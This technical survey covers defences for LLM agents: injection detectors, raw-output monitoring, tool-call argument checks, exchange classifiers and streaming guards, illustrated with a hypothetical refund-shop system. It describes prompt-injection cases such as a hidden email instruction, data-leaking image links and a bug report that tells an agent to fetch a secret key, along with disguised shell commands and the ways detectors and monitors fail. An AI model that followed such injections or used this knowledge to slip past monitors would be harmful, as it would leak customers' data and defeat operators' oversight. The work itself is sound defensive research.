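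The training data explains much of the difference. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, though not on the attacks in Liu's main test. They also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. This did not help, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results with attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those with new ones. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu's audit found no overlap between its training data and those benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on injections inside documents and tool results. The format of the training examples seems to matter more than the particular attacks.

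Long inputs can also make a detector less accurate. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long synthetic inputs, including an email summarising task. Prompt Guard 2, which flagged hardly any harmless tool results in Liu's tests, flagged 95% of the harmless inputs in the email task. Another detector flagged none of them, but it missed every attack in the other two tasks, reviewing papers and screening résumés. The shop's model A summarises emails, so the shop would be unwise to rely on either set of published figures without testing the detector on its own mail.

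### Harmless text that mentions instructions

Harmless text can resemble an attack, and an ordinary test set may contain few such examples. A customer might write, "Please ignore my previous email, the kettle works after all," or a security newsletter might quote an injection to warn about it.

Shire and Kim trained three attack detectors, the best of which had an F1 score of 0.988 on the main test. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. This detector flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test, but it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts, instructions or similar subjects, which Shire and Kim had collected from public datasets. It flagged 48.1% of another 600 harmless prompts that they wrote to be especially confusing.

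Raising the threshold did not solve the problem of false alarms, because the detector gave many harmless prompts scores close to 1. Shire and Kim tried the whole range of thresholds and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or fewer of the 872 prompts. With F1 at that level, this detector's lowest false-positive rate averaged 22.6%. Adding confusing but harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the specially written prompts but left many on the public ones. Help desk emails are about system prompts less often than the prompts in this test, so a help desk's false-positive rate would probably be lower.

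Two more general models, Prompt Guard 2 and a small version of Llama Guard, flagged fewer of the confusing prompts (15.2% and 18.0% of the combined set), but they also caught under half of the attacks in the main test. On a different harmless dataset, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 0.6% for Prompt Guard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. An operator can't assume such figures will hold for other kinds of text.

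### Guard models with a written policy

A guard model can apply rules that are hard to express as patterns, such as allowing questions about how fraud works but blocking requests for help committing it. Some guard models read the policy along with each text, while others learn it in training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two input classifiers of the second kind, from the company Astroware AI. The developers wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and used them to generate training examples. For every harmful subcategory, they also generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, to keep the classifiers from relying on alarming words.

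Across seven public benchmarks of harmful prompts, the smaller HaloGuard model had an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. The larger model had a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The developers reviewed the remaining errors and attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. These benchmarks mainly test whether a classifier recognizes a user's request for something harmful, so a good score is weak evidence that it would notice an instruction in an invoice.

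A general-purpose language model can look for injections if asked a suitable question. Liu gave two such models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks. The best small detectors do better with much less computation.

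The judges' errors depended heavily on the type of attack. One of Liu's two judges caught 1% of the BIPIA attacks that change how a model carries out the user's own task, for example by making it write its answer backwards. Liu asked the judge about actions, so it might have caught more with a different question, perhaps with more false alarms. The kettle email is similar, since it alters a summary that model A was going to write anyway. A judge that also reads the summary could compare it with the visible part of the email.

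Attackers who study a particular input detector and adapt to it can defeat it, so the detection rates above are best cases.

### When a model decides to follow an injection

A detector may find an injection but be unable to tell whether the model will follow it. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that outcome is already fixed when the model receives the injected text. Many current models can write out their reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer or make a tool call. If the outcome depends on that reasoning, no one can fully predict it by inspecting the input.

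The study used AgentDojo and several agents, mainly one built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can run with thinking on or off. Each measurement had four steps.

1. Take a recorded episode and find the first step at which the model's input contains the injected tool result.
2. Repeat the recorded tool calls up to that point, so that the simulated accounts and files are in the same state, and check that the rebuilt input matches the original exactly.
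3. Let the agent continue from there several times, eight with thinking off and four with it on, and run its tool calls until the episode ends.
4. Count a run as following the injection if the agent makes a call that changes something and contains the attacker's details, such as an account number.

Runs from the same starting point differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. If all of them follow the injection, or none do, the input determined the outcome. If only some do, the outcome depended on something that happened after the input.

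Jia and colleagues express this as a share of variance. Let p(s) be the proportion of runs from starting point s that follow the injection, and let ȳ be the proportion over all runs. The share fixed at reading time is

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

V is 1 if each starting point fully determines the outcome, and 0 if the agent follows the injection at the same rate from every starting point, with that rate strictly between 0% and 100%. If the agent followed the injection 90% of the time from half of the starting points and 10% from the other half, V would be 0.16/0.25, or 0.64.

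Across 518 starting points, V for Qwen3-8B was 0.91 with thinking off and 0.62 with thinking on. With thinking on, about 38% of the variance was therefore still undetermined after the model had received the injection. The share of starting points with split outcomes rose from 7% to 28%. Using thinking mode's randomness settings with thinking off left V almost unchanged, so extra randomness does not explain the drop.

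The wording of the injection also mattered. In the banking tasks, V fell by 0.25 when the injected text was disguised as a user message, but by only 0.06, within the margin of error, when it openly told the agent to ignore its instructions. The agent reasoned for about as long in both cases. Jia and colleagues suggest that an apparent user message gives the model a real conflict to resolve, but they have not tested this explanation directly.

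The researchers cut the model's reasoning off partway, had the agent continue from the cut four times, and compared the outcomes to see when the remaining uncertainty disappears. For banking, the input alone determined 66% of the variance. The total rose to 78% after 30% of the reasoning, 84% after half and 87% after 70%, so the decision forms gradually.

Other models behaved differently. For a small Nemotron model from NVIDIA, V fell from 0.53 to 0.30, and thinking raised its rate of following injections from 6% to 51%. Thinking lowered that rate for Qwen3-8B, from 42% to 32%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a V of only 0.52 even with thinking off, and SmolLM3, another small model, had a V of 0.25 in both modes. All the results come from one benchmark, and most of the agents continued from histories that Qwen3-8B had written. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026. An operator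 would have to repeat the measurement on its own model, which takes only a few reruns per case.

A monitor that reads only the input gives the same score to every run that starts from the same input. If one run follows the injection and another does not, the monitor can do no better than chance at telling them apart. It can still estimate how risky an input is, but the classifiers that Jia and colleagues trained did not use all the information available. They scored between 0.64 and 0.80 at ranking runs by risk, where 0.5 is chance and the best possible score ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

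This limit matters little if the monitor detects the injection and blocks it, because the model then can't follow it. The timing of the check matters more, because a model can follow an injection as soon as it receives it. Among the Qwen3-8B runs that followed an injection with thinking off, 29% in banking and 66% in workplace chat did so in the same step in which the model first received it. An input check that runs in parallel with the model call may therefore finish after the model has returned the harmful tool call, so a monitor meant to prevent harm has to hold the input until the check is complete.

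The limit matters most for inputs that the monitor misses or that it flags but lets through, as in observe mode. A could receive two identical copies of the kettle email and include a false approval in only one of the summaries. The logged inputs would be identical, so the shop would have to read A's outputs to learn which customer's refund to stop.

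## Inspecting raw output before the application validates it

Monitoring a model's outputs helps most when it happens before the application validates them. Validation code may strip formatting, add missing brackets, or discard a response and request another, so the raw response can contain evidence that later components never receive.

### What a raw response contains

A response contains more than the model's text. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* shows an example with an identifier, a list of content blocks, a stop reason and token counts. Each block holds one item, such as a piece of text or a tool call.

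| Part of the response | Example from the refund system | What a monitor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | C's draft reply | Leaked information, false statements, suspicious links |
| Tool calls | Refund £38 on order 4471 | The tool and the values that B chose |
| Stop reason | B stopped to make a tool call | Whether the response is complete |
| Refusal details | The policy category behind a refusal | What kind of request the provider's filter stopped |
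| Token counts | 2,400 in, 45 out | Empty or unusually long responses |
| Reasoning, if the provider exposes it | B's notes on why the order qualifies | Possible clues to why B chose the refund |

Anthropic's models stop for one of seven reasons. The model may have finished, called a tool, refused, reached the length limit in the request, or filled its context window (the most text it can handle at once). It may also have written a phrase that the developer chose as a stopping point, or paused during a long series of searches that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Refusals arrive with the usual HTTP success code, so an operator who watches only for errors will miss them.

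Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* describes a more detailed format. It has separate codes for malformed tool calls and calls to undeclared functions. Other codes show that a response stopped because it might contain sensitive personal information or text recited from a source. A response can also include the probability the model assigned to each token. Google suggests that low probabilities may point to invented facts, though a model can also assign a high probability to a wrong account number. The token counts include the model's reasoning, so a log can show how much a model reasoned even when the reasoning is hidden.

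### What later code removes

The software that receives the response can discard some of this information. The Rust client library documented in docs.rs' *StopReason* recognises six stop reasons, with names that match Anthropic's. It converts any other value to "Other" and discards the original. The six don't include a full context window, so an application built on this library could not tell that a response had stopped for that reason.

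An application can also mistake a failed tool call for an empty answer. A developer described such a case on Google's forum, in *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL on function-response continuation with large context*. In a conversation with a lot of repetitive text, a Gemini model's second response consistently contained only empty text and no tool call. The software raised no error, and only the finish reason showed that the model had produced a malformed tool call.

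Retries remove the most failures from validated output. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) measured this effect in nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each run took one question through three steps, and the response at each step had to fit a format described in the prompt. If it did not, the program sent the error message back to the model and tried again, up to three more times.

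The models made 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 (28.2%) failed validation, yet 948 of the 973 runs finished. A log of only the final outcomes would show a 97% success rate, even though only 75.7% of first attempts were valid. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accounted for 878 of the failures; the other models' failure rate was 9.3%. None of Haiku's 475 first attempts passed, but it still finished 142 of its 166 runs, averaging more than nine attempts per finished run.

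Haiku's first attempts all failed because it wrapped its answers in a Markdown code fence, a pair of markers that tell a program to display text as code. Many applications strip the fence automatically. When Amit Verma removed it from the 681 fenced failures, 48.0% passed. The others broke another rule, usually a length limit, which the original error message had not mentioned. In 24 cases, a step used up all its retries. The answer had been too long from the first attempt in all 24, but in 23 the model received only one message about length before the retries ran out.

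A retry can also hide a more serious fault than these formatting mistakes. Suppose model B first requests a £380 refund for the £38 kettle. The shop's validation code rejects the amount and retries, and B then requests £38. The customer gets the right refund, but nobody at the shop learns that B sometimes multiplies refunds by ten.

Developers may have good reasons to retry silently. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a test system that allowed up to 20 silent retries per episode, because models often repeated an invalid request when shown their error. Other code repairs the response. The program in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) cuts any text outside the outermost braces, removes control characters and adds missing braces. If B wrote "I could not confirm which account to use" above its tool call, code like this would delete the warning and keep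 the call. The study's program can also substitute a fixed answer, "GREEN", if parsing or the model call still fails after a set number of tries (ten by default), though the study's main model never needed this fallback.

Refusals can also go unrecorded. Anthropic advises developers to retry most refused requests on another of its models, which helps innocent customers. But if an application stores only the final answer, it loses the series of refusals that a user gets by repeatedly rewording a harmful request.

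A monitor therefore needs to record every attempt, and the stop reason exactly as the provider sent it, before any repair code runs.

### Which faults validation catches

Monitoring and validation both catch errors in an output's form, but they differ on errors in its meaning. In this table, "ordinary validation" means the checks on format, tool names and permissions that most applications make. An application can add stricter rules.

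| Fault | Ordinary validation | What a monitor of raw output can add |
|---|---|---|
| Broken structure | Catches it, then usually repairs or retries | The original text and the number of attempts |
| Truncated response | Catches most incomplete tool calls but passes incomplete prose | The stop reason |
| Invented tool or argument name | Catches it | The name that the model tried to use |
| Missing tool call | Has nothing to check | A comparison of the finished task with the request |
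| Secret or system prompt in a reply | Passes it as text | A search for known secrets and for passages from the prompt |
| Private data in a valid argument | Passes it if the type is right | A check of the value against the purpose of the call |
| Link that carries data out | Catches it only if the application restricts links | The full address, before any code removes it |
| Unsafe code | Passes code that parses | A search for dangerous operations, or a guard model's verdict |
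| Tool call unrelated to the request | Passes it if the tool is available | A comparison of the call with the conversation |
| Wrong value in a suitable call | Passes it if the format is right | A comparison of the value with the input |

Invented tool names are the clearest case for validation. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) describes a typical validator with three rules. The function must exist, the argument names must match its definition and include all the required ones, and each value must have the right data type. A call to an invented tool would fail even without validation, because the harness has nothing to run, but the monitor's copy is still useful for diagnosis. If B tries to call a tool named "override_supervisor", the shop would want to know which text in the input suggested it.

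Truncation is harder to catch. An incomplete tool call usually lacks its closing brace and fails to parse, but repair code may add the brace. Suppose B writes a refund call whose last field tells the payment service to wait for a supervisor. If B reaches its length limit just before that field, the repaired call is valid and the payment service issues the refund immediately. In ordinary prose, C's reply could end before the sentence asking the customer to return the kettle, and a format check would not detect the omission. In both cases, the stop reason shows that the output was cut off.

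Truncation can also look like a lack of ability. Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave one small model the same school mathematics problems with different length limits. At 256 tokens, the model hit the limit on 59.2% of the problems and got 51.6% right. At 1,024 tokens, it almost never hit the limit and got 93.2% right. An operator who saw only the answers at the lower limit might have replaced the model instead of raising the limit.

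Many providers can force a model's output to fit a format by ruling out any token that would break it. This prevents most parsing failures but does little to make the output correct. Luv Verma tested the technique on tool calls from three small open models. For Qwen3-8B, the share of calls in a valid format rose from 84.5% to 100%, while the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, so forcing the format changed nothing, and about 45% of their calls were wrong. Larger models would probably do better, but their format scores would be no better a measure of correctness.

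The same tests included requests for which no available tool was suitable. Mistral-7B made a tool call on 54% of them, Llama-3.1-8B on 21% and Qwen3-8B on 8.5%. Validation would pass any such call that was correctly formatted, so recognising that no tool was needed requires reading the user's question.

Stronger models more often make the opposite mistake of leaving out a necessary tool call. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, on 580 office and customer-service scenarios. Missing tool calls made up 52% to 57% of the stronger models' failures. In one kind of failure, an agent created a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. Validation misses this because it examines only the calls the model made, and the call to create the event is valid.

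Naik and colleagues then added three checks that run before each tool call: one for bad arguments, one for skipped tools, and one for redundant or irrelevant calls. Together they recovered 19.9% of the failures, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The checks had access to the agent's plan as well as the call, so a monitor with less context might recover fewer.

### Leaks, links and unsafe code

A monitor can check for a leaked system prompt by searching the response for long passages from the prompt, which it already has from the request. This search would miss a translation or a loose paraphrase, so a guard model may need to compare the two texts. The patterns that scan inputs for access keys and card numbers also work on outputs.

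Private information is more difficult, because the model may be allowed to read it but not to pass it on. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a document pressures a model to share too much. They gave five DeepSeek and Claude configurations a made-up customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a tool call to prepare a product offer. A memo with the request claimed that the offer required these details.

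The models put protected details into the tool call in 60 of 120 sessions, usually three or four details at a time. This happened in 66.7% of sessions with the weakest privacy instructions and 26.7% with the strictest, where all the leaks came from the Claude configurations. The attack used invented people, and the researchers captured the calls without sending them anywhere, so the figures do not measure how often deployed systems leak data. A monitor should still read tool arguments, because the model may make the call without mentioning the details to the user, and a check on the final reply could then miss the leak.

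Some leaks happen when an application displays the response. Many chat programs render Markdown, a simple text format, and load any image the text refers to. An attacker can inject an instruction for the model to include an image whose web address contains the customer's name and order history. When the program fetches the image, it sends that address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server, even if the user doesn't click on anything. Kim and colleagues note that richer interfaces of this kind widen the range of possible attacks.

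An application can prevent this by loading images only from approved sites. But if its code only deletes other links, the shop won't know that an attack nearly worked. The raw output still has the full address, which identifies the attacker's server and the data the link would have sent.

Unsafe code can pass every format check because dangerous commands are usually valid. Simple pattern matching also misses disguised commands. For example, an attacker can store the name of the delete command in a variable and then run the variable, so the usual dangerous phrase never appears. *AgentTrust* describes software that first undoes nine kinds of disguise and then applies 170 rules to the result. It correctly classified 95.0% of 300 test cases that the developer had written. It scored 96.7% on 630 further cases, and about 93% on disguised commands, but the developer had already adjusted the rules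 in response to these cases. The software would probably score lower against new disguises.

Another group of detectors in the same software checks the order of actions. Reading a file of passwords, encoding it and uploading the result can each be routine, but together they amount to theft. A monitor that examines each response separately would miss this pattern.

### Tool calls unrelated to the request

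A check needs the user's request to determine whether a call serves it. In *Securing AI agents*, Matsuzaki demonstrates this with an agent asked to summarise a bug report that contains a hidden instruction to fetch a secret key and include it in the reply. He ran the attack against two designs, one of which uses a product sold by his employer, Datadog.

In the first design, Amazon's service runs the agent. Before a tool call runs, the developer's check receives only the call's name and arguments, so it cannot detect that fetching a key is unrelated to a bug report. The check can also scan what the tool returns, and in the demonstration it recognised the key at that point, after the tool had fetched it. In the second design, the developer runs the agent and can send the whole conversation to the check. That check flagged, in order, the hidden instruction, the call to fetch the key before it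 ran, and the leaked key in the final answer. Either design could have stopped the leak if blocking had been switched on. The demonstration staged a single attack with a dummy key, so it does not provide a detection rate.

*ToolSafe* (2026) defines the task more formally. Before each tool call, a guard model receives the proposed action, the user's request, the history of earlier actions and their results, and the tool's description if available. It then checks whether the action is unsafe. A monitor at the model boundary usually has all four inputs, because the request to the model contains the history and the tool descriptions.

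A guard that has the right material can still give the wrong answer. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a guard of this type and breaks down its errors. Of the unsafe steps it missed, 19.8% involved malicious intent that it failed to recognise. Misunderstood tools, breaches of permission or privacy, and risks that built up over several steps each accounted for 17.5%. It also mistook poor work for danger, with problems such as inefficient planning making up 20.8% of its false alarms.

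### A refund to the wrong account

Suppose the refund tool takes the order number, the amount and the account to pay as arguments. The customer paid for the kettle from an account ending in 3306. The shop's record for order 4471 also lists her brother's account, ending in 8812, because he paid for an earlier order to the same address. The refund policy, which is in B's input, requires the shop to return money to the account that paid. This time the email contains no hidden line, but B picks the wrong account and returns a call to refund £38 on order 4471 to the account ending in 8812.

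| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The response with the required format | Pass |
| Tool and arguments | The names and data types with the tool's definition | Pass |
| Order and amount | 4471 and £38 with the shop's records | Pass |
| Account format | The number of digits and the sort code | Pass |
| Refund limit | £38 with the £100 limit | Pass |
| Guard model that reads only the output | The call with general rules on harmful content | Pass |
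| Comparison with the input | The account in the call with the account that paid | Fail |

The shop should write a validation rule for this fault, but someone has to anticipate it first. A monitor with access to both the input and the output can find the mismatch without a refund-specific rule, if it makes the right comparison.

The easiest comparison checks whether the value appears anywhere in the input. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) includes a prompt for a guard model that does roughly this. The prompt instructs the guard to treat an account or recipient from an earlier tool result as not suspicious, and to raise an alarm only for clear signs of an attacker. The check would catch an account number that B had made up, but it would pass the brother's account, which is in the order record.

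A second method labels each value in the call with its origin. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a system in which a combined value keeps all its origins and takes the lowest trust level among them, and each argument has to satisfy a rule for its role. This would stop an attacker who put an account number in the email. It would also let the refund to the brother through, because his account comes from the shop's own database.

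*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes software that can check some ambiguous calls against a list of accounts, recipients and other values from earlier harmless runs. This works best for a company that pays the same suppliers every month. Most of the shop's customers ask for a refund only once, so their accounts would not be on the list, while the brother's might be there from an earlier refund.

When a wrong value comes from trusted material, the application can find the fault only by comparing the value with what the user or the policy authorised. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested this on 50 such cases. In one, a user asks an agent to send a summary to their manager, but the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. Checking only the source of the value let all 50 calls through. The researchers'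 own software, IntentFlow, also compared each value with a list of what the user had authorised. It stopped all 50 calls and allowed all 50 harmless tasks in the same set.

In the test that produced that perfect score, Ameur and colleagues gave the software a prepared list of what each user had authorised. The test therefore measured the comparison with that list and left out most of the difficulty of working out what a user wants. On a larger set of 200 attacks, IntentFlow let 12.0% through, compared with 50.5% for a check on sources alone. Every attack that got past it changed the content of a message, event or file rather than its destination. In another test, on the addresses of online services, it stopped all 30 attacks but allowed only 14 of 30 harmless requests. Passing doubtful cases to a person raised that to 28, assuming the person always answered correctly.

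A stricter rule in the same study required each value to appear word for word in the user's request. It also stopped all 50 wrong values, but it rejected 16 of the 50 harmless tasks, mostly because the user had referred to a person or service by an informal name. Such a rule would block nearly every refund at the shop, because customers rarely include an account number when they complain about a kettle.

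For the shop, the authorisation is spread over several parts of the input. The customer asks for a refund, the policy requires it to go to the account that paid, and the order record identifies that account. A guard model has to combine these and compare the result with B's call. It can fail even on a simpler case. In an example from *PROVISO* (2026), a user asks a banking agent to make an additional payment for a music subscription after a price rise. Text planted in a transaction supplies a different account, and the agent tries to redirect a scheduled payment to it. The guard model in the test allowed the call.

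### Judging an output together with its input

An exchange classifier is a guard model that judges an output together with the input that produced it. The best-known measurement of whether this helps is in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and it concerns harmful chatbot answers, not tool calls. The paper compares two systems that Anthropic built to stop its models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

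The older system used one classifier for the input and another for the output. Testers had found that they could get past it by making the request or the answer look harmless on its own. The newer system used a single exchange classifier, which first assessed the prompt and then, as the model wrote its response, judged the response alongside the prompt.

Testers looked for a method that would get useful answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure when one attack got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

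| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model protected | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Serious failures per million queries | About 19 | About 9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost | 1 | About 1.5 |

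The failure rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break and every query had the same chance of success, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still happen about a quarter of the time. The 100-hour figure comes from a single attack.

The systems also differed in ways besides what their classifiers read. They protected different models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine how robust such a system is. The size of the classifiers may matter more. The older system checked outputs with a smaller model, while the exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, so some of the improvement could come from having a more capable model read the output. A fairer test would have given the old output classifier the same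 model. The larger model also made the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, though later versions with cheaper first-stage screening cost far less.

The researchers did not train the exchange classifier specially for its task, which does suggest that the additional context was useful. They used the kind of classifier they already had for inputs and gave it the response as well. An operator with a working input classifier could try this on its own traffic before building anything new.

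In the refund system, an exchange classifier would be most useful on model A's call, where it could catch the false approval. It would need suitable instructions or training, since a false approval has little in common with a question about weapons. It would probably find nothing wrong with model B's call, because the refund is consistent with B's input.

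## Checking output while it is being generated

A chat application usually displays a reply while the model is still generating it, because few customers will wait for the whole reply. A guard model is most reliable when it checks a complete reply, but by then the customer may have read it.

The refund system avoids this conflict. The output of models A and B goes only to other software, and model C's reply goes out by email, so the shop can check every response in full before using it. But suppose the shop adds a live chat in which C's replies appear a few words at a time.

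A guard that reads an unfinished reply can stop a harmless one or miss a harmful one. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that stops a reply at the last word of "how to overdose", even though the reply is about preventing overdoses. A harmful reply can also open with several harmless sentences. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives a rough measure of how much worse guards perform on unfinished replies. The Qwen developers trained one guard to read complete responses and another, Qwen3Guard-Stream, to classify each token as it arrives. The token-by-token guard's F1 scores were about two points lower on average, on a scale of 0 to 100.

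### When the guard runs

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard's schedule as a list of the points in a response at which the guard runs. For a response y of T tokens, a guard that checks every token has the schedule Γ_tok(y) = (1, 2, …, T), and a guard that waits for the end has Γ_resp(y) = (T). A sentence-level guard runs at points τ₁, τ₂, …, where each τᵢ is the first token after τᵢ₋₁ that ends a sentence or the response. At each point, the guard reads the user's question and everything the model has written so far.

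How much of a response the user sees before the guard blocks it depends on when the guard checks the text and on whether the application holds text back until the guard approves it.

| Schedule | Seen before a block if text appears immediately | Seen before a block if the application holds text |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | Everything up to the flagged token, plus any tokens that arrive before the verdict | The tokens already approved |
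| Every sentence | Everything up to the end of the flagged sentence, plus any tokens that arrive before the verdict | The sentences already approved |
| Whole response | The whole response | Nothing, but the user waits for the whole response |

Checking every token stops a reply soonest, but it takes T guard decisions instead of one, and many of them concern half a phrase.

### SentGuard's buffer

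Yu and colleagues' guard, SentGuard, checks sentences while the model continues to write.

1. The model writes into a buffer that the user cannot see.
2. At each punctuation mark, the software cuts off the text so far as a chunk. Commas count, and decimal points get no special treatment, so "£38.50" would straddle two chunks. The average chunk is about ten tokens long.
3. SentGuard reads the question and the response up to the end of the chunk, and answers "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe".
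4. Meanwhile, the model writes the next chunk into the buffer.
5. If the verdict is "safe", the application displays the chunk. If it is "unsafe", the application can stop the model or replace the rest of the reply with a refusal. A strict setting treats "uncertain" as "unsafe".
6. After the last chunk, the user waits for one final check.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, an average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If model C wrote 40 tokens a second and the shop checked and released each chunk as it was generated, a customer would see the first words after about 0.3 seconds, compared with about four seconds if the shop held the whole reply.

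The buffer delays the end of the reply by

(M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(Mv)) + D

where M is the number of chunks, D the time per check, N the number of tokens and v the model's speed in tokens per second. The term N/(Mv) is the time the model needs to write one chunk. As long as that is longer than a check, the checks finish in the background and only the last one adds any delay, which is 36 milliseconds here. With these figures, the guard keeps up until the model reaches about 280 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second the total delay is still only about a tenth of a second. If the model paused for every check, the delay would be 576 milliseconds at any speed. Yu and colleagues worked these delays out from simulated replays, so a live service with network delays and many simultaneous users might be slower.

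The buffer does not protect against harm that builds up gradually. For example, a chat reply might give away another customer's town, employer and illness in three separate sentences. The guard may detect the leak only at the third, and Yu and colleagues warn that the application cannot withdraw text it has already released.

### How early the guard catches unsafe replies

Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences. Its streaming false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses flagged at any point, was 7.41%. The table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream and Llama Guard 4. "Caught" means flagged within two sentences, and "false" is the streaming false-positive rate.

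| Test set | SentGuard: caught | SentGuard: false | Qwen3Guard-Stream: caught | Qwen3Guard-Stream: false | Llama Guard 4: caught | Llama Guard 4: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 10.8% | 56.4% | 6.4% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 15.3% | 78.2% | 12.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 3.8% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 4.0% | 41.9% | 7.7% |
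| StreamSafe | 89.8% | about 4.8% | 36.9% | 12.6% | 30.8% | 27.1% |

StreamSafe favours SentGuard because Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe and trained SentGuard on other examples from the same collection. When StreamSafe is excluded from the averages, the three guards have nearly the same false-positive rate, about 8%. SentGuard still catches more within two sentences, averaging 91% against 78% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 65% for Llama Guard 4.

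Most of this lead probably comes from training on unfinished responses. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete responses, the share of harmful responses it caught within two sentences on WildGuardTest fell from 88.7% to 61.3%. Llama Guard 4 is designed for complete responses, so its figures show roughly what an operator would get by repeatedly running an ordinary guard on a response as it grows.

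The two sentences in this measure are two chunks, or about twenty tokens, counted from the start of the response. A guard therefore gets credit for flagging an opening that is still harmless and loses credit for correctly waiting for harm that begins in the fifth sentence. The Qwen team used a more informative test, in which people marked the sentence where each of 813 responses became unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86% of cases. It had more difficulty when the text included the model's reasoning, which is long and loosely organised, and detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

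### Why repeated checks raise more false alarms

A guard that checks a harmless reply after each of 16 chunks has 16 chances to raise a false alarm, compared with one for a guard that runs only once, and a single false alarm cuts the reply off. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual rule for scoring such guards, which counts a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any time.

If a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of unfinished harmless texts and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 checks is 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or about 7.7%. Real mistakes are not independent, because each text contains the previous one, so the true figure would be lower. But it cannot be lower than the guard's false-positive rate on complete responses, because the last check always covers the complete response. A false-positive rate measured during streaming is therefore not directly comparable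 with one measured only on complete responses.

Repeated checks also give a guard more chances to catch real harm. Wang and colleagues tested small versions of both Qwen guards on attacks against GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time with the guard that read the question and the complete response, and 17.2% with the streaming guard. But the streaming guard wrongly refused 28.4% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, compared with 17.1% for the other guard.

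Requiring more than one flag can reduce false alarms. Qwen3Guard-Stream counts a response as unsafe only when it flags two consecutive tokens, which removes isolated mistakes. Wang and colleagues add a slower second check. When the streaming guard flags a token, a second model predicts how the reply will continue, reasons about the whole reply and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the reply only if both models classify it as unsafe. With some extra training alone, the wrongful-refusal rate was 28.7%, and adding the second check lowered it to 7.2%. The main model continues to write while the second check runs, so the application has to hold back the new text to keep the user from seeing it before the check finishes.

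### Keeping up with the model

Some applications display each token immediately and run the guard alongside. How much the user then sees depends on the guard's speed relative to the model's. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, define the decision ratio as

ρ = r/ḡ

where r is the time the guard takes per decision and ḡ is the average time the model takes per token. The number of extra tokens that reach the user before the block takes effect is then roughly

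max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up to a whole number.

Kavumba and colleagues' largest guard took 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 9.8 milliseconds per token. The ratio of guard time to token time is 0.969, so the guard finishes checking each token just before the next one arrives, and no extra tokens get through. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 99.2 milliseconds per token, which lowers the ratio to 0.096. A guard that is barely fast enough for a small model can therefore have plenty of time to spare with a large one.

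Every pair in their tests had a ratio below 1. If a guard took 25 milliseconds per decision alongside the smaller Llama, the ratio would be about 2.55, and the guard would flag a token only after two more had appeared.

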